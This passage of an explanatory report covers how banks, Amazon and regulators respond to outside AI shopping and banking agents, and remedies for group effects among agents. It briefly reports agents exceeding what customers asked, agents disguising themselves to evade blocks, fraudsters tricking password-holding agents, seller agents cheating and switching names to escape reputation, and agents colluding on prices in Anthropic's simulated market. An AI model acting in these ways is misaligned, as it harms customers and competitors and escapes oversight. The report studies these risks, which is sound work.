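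The result may also depend on where an agent runs. Ballard Spahr reports that the court relied partly on Comet sending what is on the screen through the user's own device. Muse runs on a virtual machine, presumably on Meta's servers, so a court could decide that Meta is accessing Amazon. If the customer is responsible instead, the customer may be breaking Amazon's terms. The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could then bring claims against its customers.

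By late November Amazon and Meta were negotiating. Herrera (2026), in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*, reports that the main issues were search results and advertising. Amazon has a $68.6 billion advertising business, and an agent could bypass the adverts. On 25 November it was unclear whether they would reach a deal.

### Banks and the customer's password

Most of the large US banks that have taken a position let outside agents read account data but not move money.

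| Institution | Position on outside agents | Date |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | May not log in with a customer's password; may read data through approved services | Confirmed 13 October 2026 |
| Citigroup | May not log in or make transactions; may read limited data through approved services | Confirmed 16 October 2026 |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents; is developing connections that cannot move money | Confirmed 16 October 2026 |
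| Wells Fargo | Customers may use them at their own risk | Terms in force since 24 November 2026 |

JPMorgan has also written new terms that make customers responsible for what an agent does with their account. The National Law Review says the terms take effect on 1 January 2027. *Bankerna*, on the Swedish business site Realtid, says the bank changed its terms on 27 October, which may be when it published them.

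Wells Fargo's terms are unusually strict about liability. The bank treats an agent's instructions as the customer's own, even if the agent exceeds its authority, and does not commit to monitoring agents. The customer has to withdraw an agent's access in time, keep proof of the withdrawal, and produce it on request. Under these terms, a customer who cancels an agent on Monday but doesn't tell the bank until Wednesday is liable for a payment the agent makes on Tuesday. Realtid notes that such terms apply only as far as the law allows.

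Customers control some of the risk because they choose the agent and give it instructions that the bank never sees, so there is a reasonable case for making them liable. However, the company that sells the agent can inspect the model and fix its errors, which customers cannot do, and an agreement between bank and customer gives the company little reason to do either. Citi also holds customers responsible if someone hacks their agent, but TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that customers who use Citi's own AI tools face no extra liability.

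Bank of America is developing protocols to determine who is liable for payments that an AI authorises, and it wants a person to approve money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

The problem is still small. In IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*, Schwab's chief executive says blocked attempts by major agents number in the "tens and twenties" a week. Some agents reportedly tried to do more than customers had asked, but Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed reports of customers losing money as a result.

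### Standards without force

With shared standards, banks and shops would not each have to invent their own rules. NIST, the US government's standards agency, runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative that supports open protocols for agents and research on their security and identity. The initiative first asked for public comments on security by 9 March 2026 and on identity and authorisation by 2 April. It planned to hold listening sessions from April and has promised research and guidelines.

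According to the law firm Pillsbury, the identity project explores how existing login and permission standards could apply to agents, and may lead to a demonstration. It focuses on systems inside companies, so it may not solve the café's problem of dealing with a stranger. NIST's frameworks are not binding, but Pillsbury notes that they often influence what regulators and buyers expect.

A federal rule on access to bank data would have more force. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau required banks to share customers' data, free of charge, with third parties the customers had authorised. A court blocked enforcement, and in August 2026 the bureau sent a revised proposal for government review. The National Law Review lists fees and who counts as a customer's authorised representative among the open questions, and both matter a great deal for agents.

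### Open access or permission

Supporters of open access argue that customers should be free to choose the software that acts for them. Two groups of civil-liberties and technology organisations backed Perplexity in the appeal through the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) and the EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The court also thought that banning Comet's agent from Amazon would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

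The companies that block agents also have money at stake. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned that agents could move household savings from accounts paying about 0.1 per cent to alternatives paying 3.3 to 5 per cent. By one estimate, this could cost banks $47 billion a year. Amazon and several banks are building their own agents, and they have less incentive than outside developers to let those agents send customers elsewhere.

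The case for gatekeeping is strongest where customers share passwords with their agents. An agent with a password has all the customer's permissions, and a fraudster who tricks the agent can use them too. Shops also have an interest in how others present their goods. Amazon's chief executive said earlier in 2026 that shopping agents often got prices and other data wrong. Amazon argues that food-delivery apps and online travel agencies normally need a business's agreement before selling on its behalf, so shopping agents should too.

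But requiring permission favours large companies. Herrera reports that a deal between Amazon and Meta would probably need the approval of both chief executives, and a start-up with a better agent is unlikely to get that kind of attention. If every large shop admits only its chosen partners, customers will need several agents to compare prices.

The investor David Sacks, quoted in The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026), wants banks to support agents that act on a user's instructions, with read-only access as an interim step. He cites American Express, whose connection to Muse lets users grant, limit and withdraw access. This approach seems better than sharing passwords or blocking every agent, because it removes most of the security objection without taking away the customer's choice.

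An agent that identifies itself is easier to block. If a shop turns away identified agents but misses disguised ones, developers have a reason to disguise theirs. A duty to identify agents is therefore more likely to work if it comes with a right of access, such as a rule that a shop must admit any agent that meets a published standard. Shops would lose some control over whom they deal with, and somebody would have to enforce the standard.

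### Remedies for groups of agents

Checking agents one at a time would not stop sellers' agents from matching prices or a thousand copies of one agent from making the same mistake. Researchers and commentators have proposed several remedies for these group effects but have tested few of them.

Reputation works by making bad behaviour lead to losses later. Suppose a seller's agent earns $2 on each honest sale but could keep $100 by not delivering an order. If it can return under a new name and trade as before, it loses nothing by cheating. If new sellers earn nothing on their first 60 sales, because they have to offer discounts to win trust, starting again costs the agent $120, which is more than it gained by cheating. Honest newcomers also bear this cost. Tying the record to a lasting owner avoids much of it, because an owner with a good record can launch a new agent without having to win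 trust again.

In Anthropic's trial, a listener had to learn which of four scouts was lying. This is only a partial test, because the scouts could not change their names. Moltbook had about 88 accounts for every person behind them in early February, so a record kept for each account would have been easy to escape by switching accounts.

Rate limits are meant to reduce congestion and slow agents down. In Anthropic's job-queue trial, a limit of one request a minute would have removed nearly all the traffic. Anthropic did not report a run with such a limit, so the effect on the number of completed jobs is unknown. An owner who can start a thousand copies of an agent can get around a limit on each agent, so the limit has to apply to the owner.

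Trading halts interrupt feedback and give people time to investigate. The best evidence for them is the pause that ended the fall in the 2010 flash crash, but that was a single event. AI agents are slower than trading programs, so they would need a longer pause, which would also delay legitimate orders. If a sudden rise in activity triggers the halt, someone could deliberately create that rise to stop a competitor's sales.

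The tests of shared errors and of pricing gave little support to the idea that mixing models makes agents' errors less alike. Mixing may still be worthwhile where it costs little, because a second model sometimes catches what the first missed.

Shared forums would let agents agree on rules, such as how often to ask for a place in a queue. Anthropic proposed this after its queue trial but has not reported testing it. The closest test is the simulated fishery based on Fishbanks, where agents that exchanged conditional plans did better, perhaps partly because of the software that combined the plans. Discussion without enforcement has limits, though. In DeepMind's mathematics trial, complaints did not stop the false proofs.

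A forum can also help agents collude, as private messages did for sellers in Anthropic's simulated market. Agents that share a delivery queue have good reason to discuss who goes first, but if they also sell competing products, the forum's operator would have to keep them from discussing prices.
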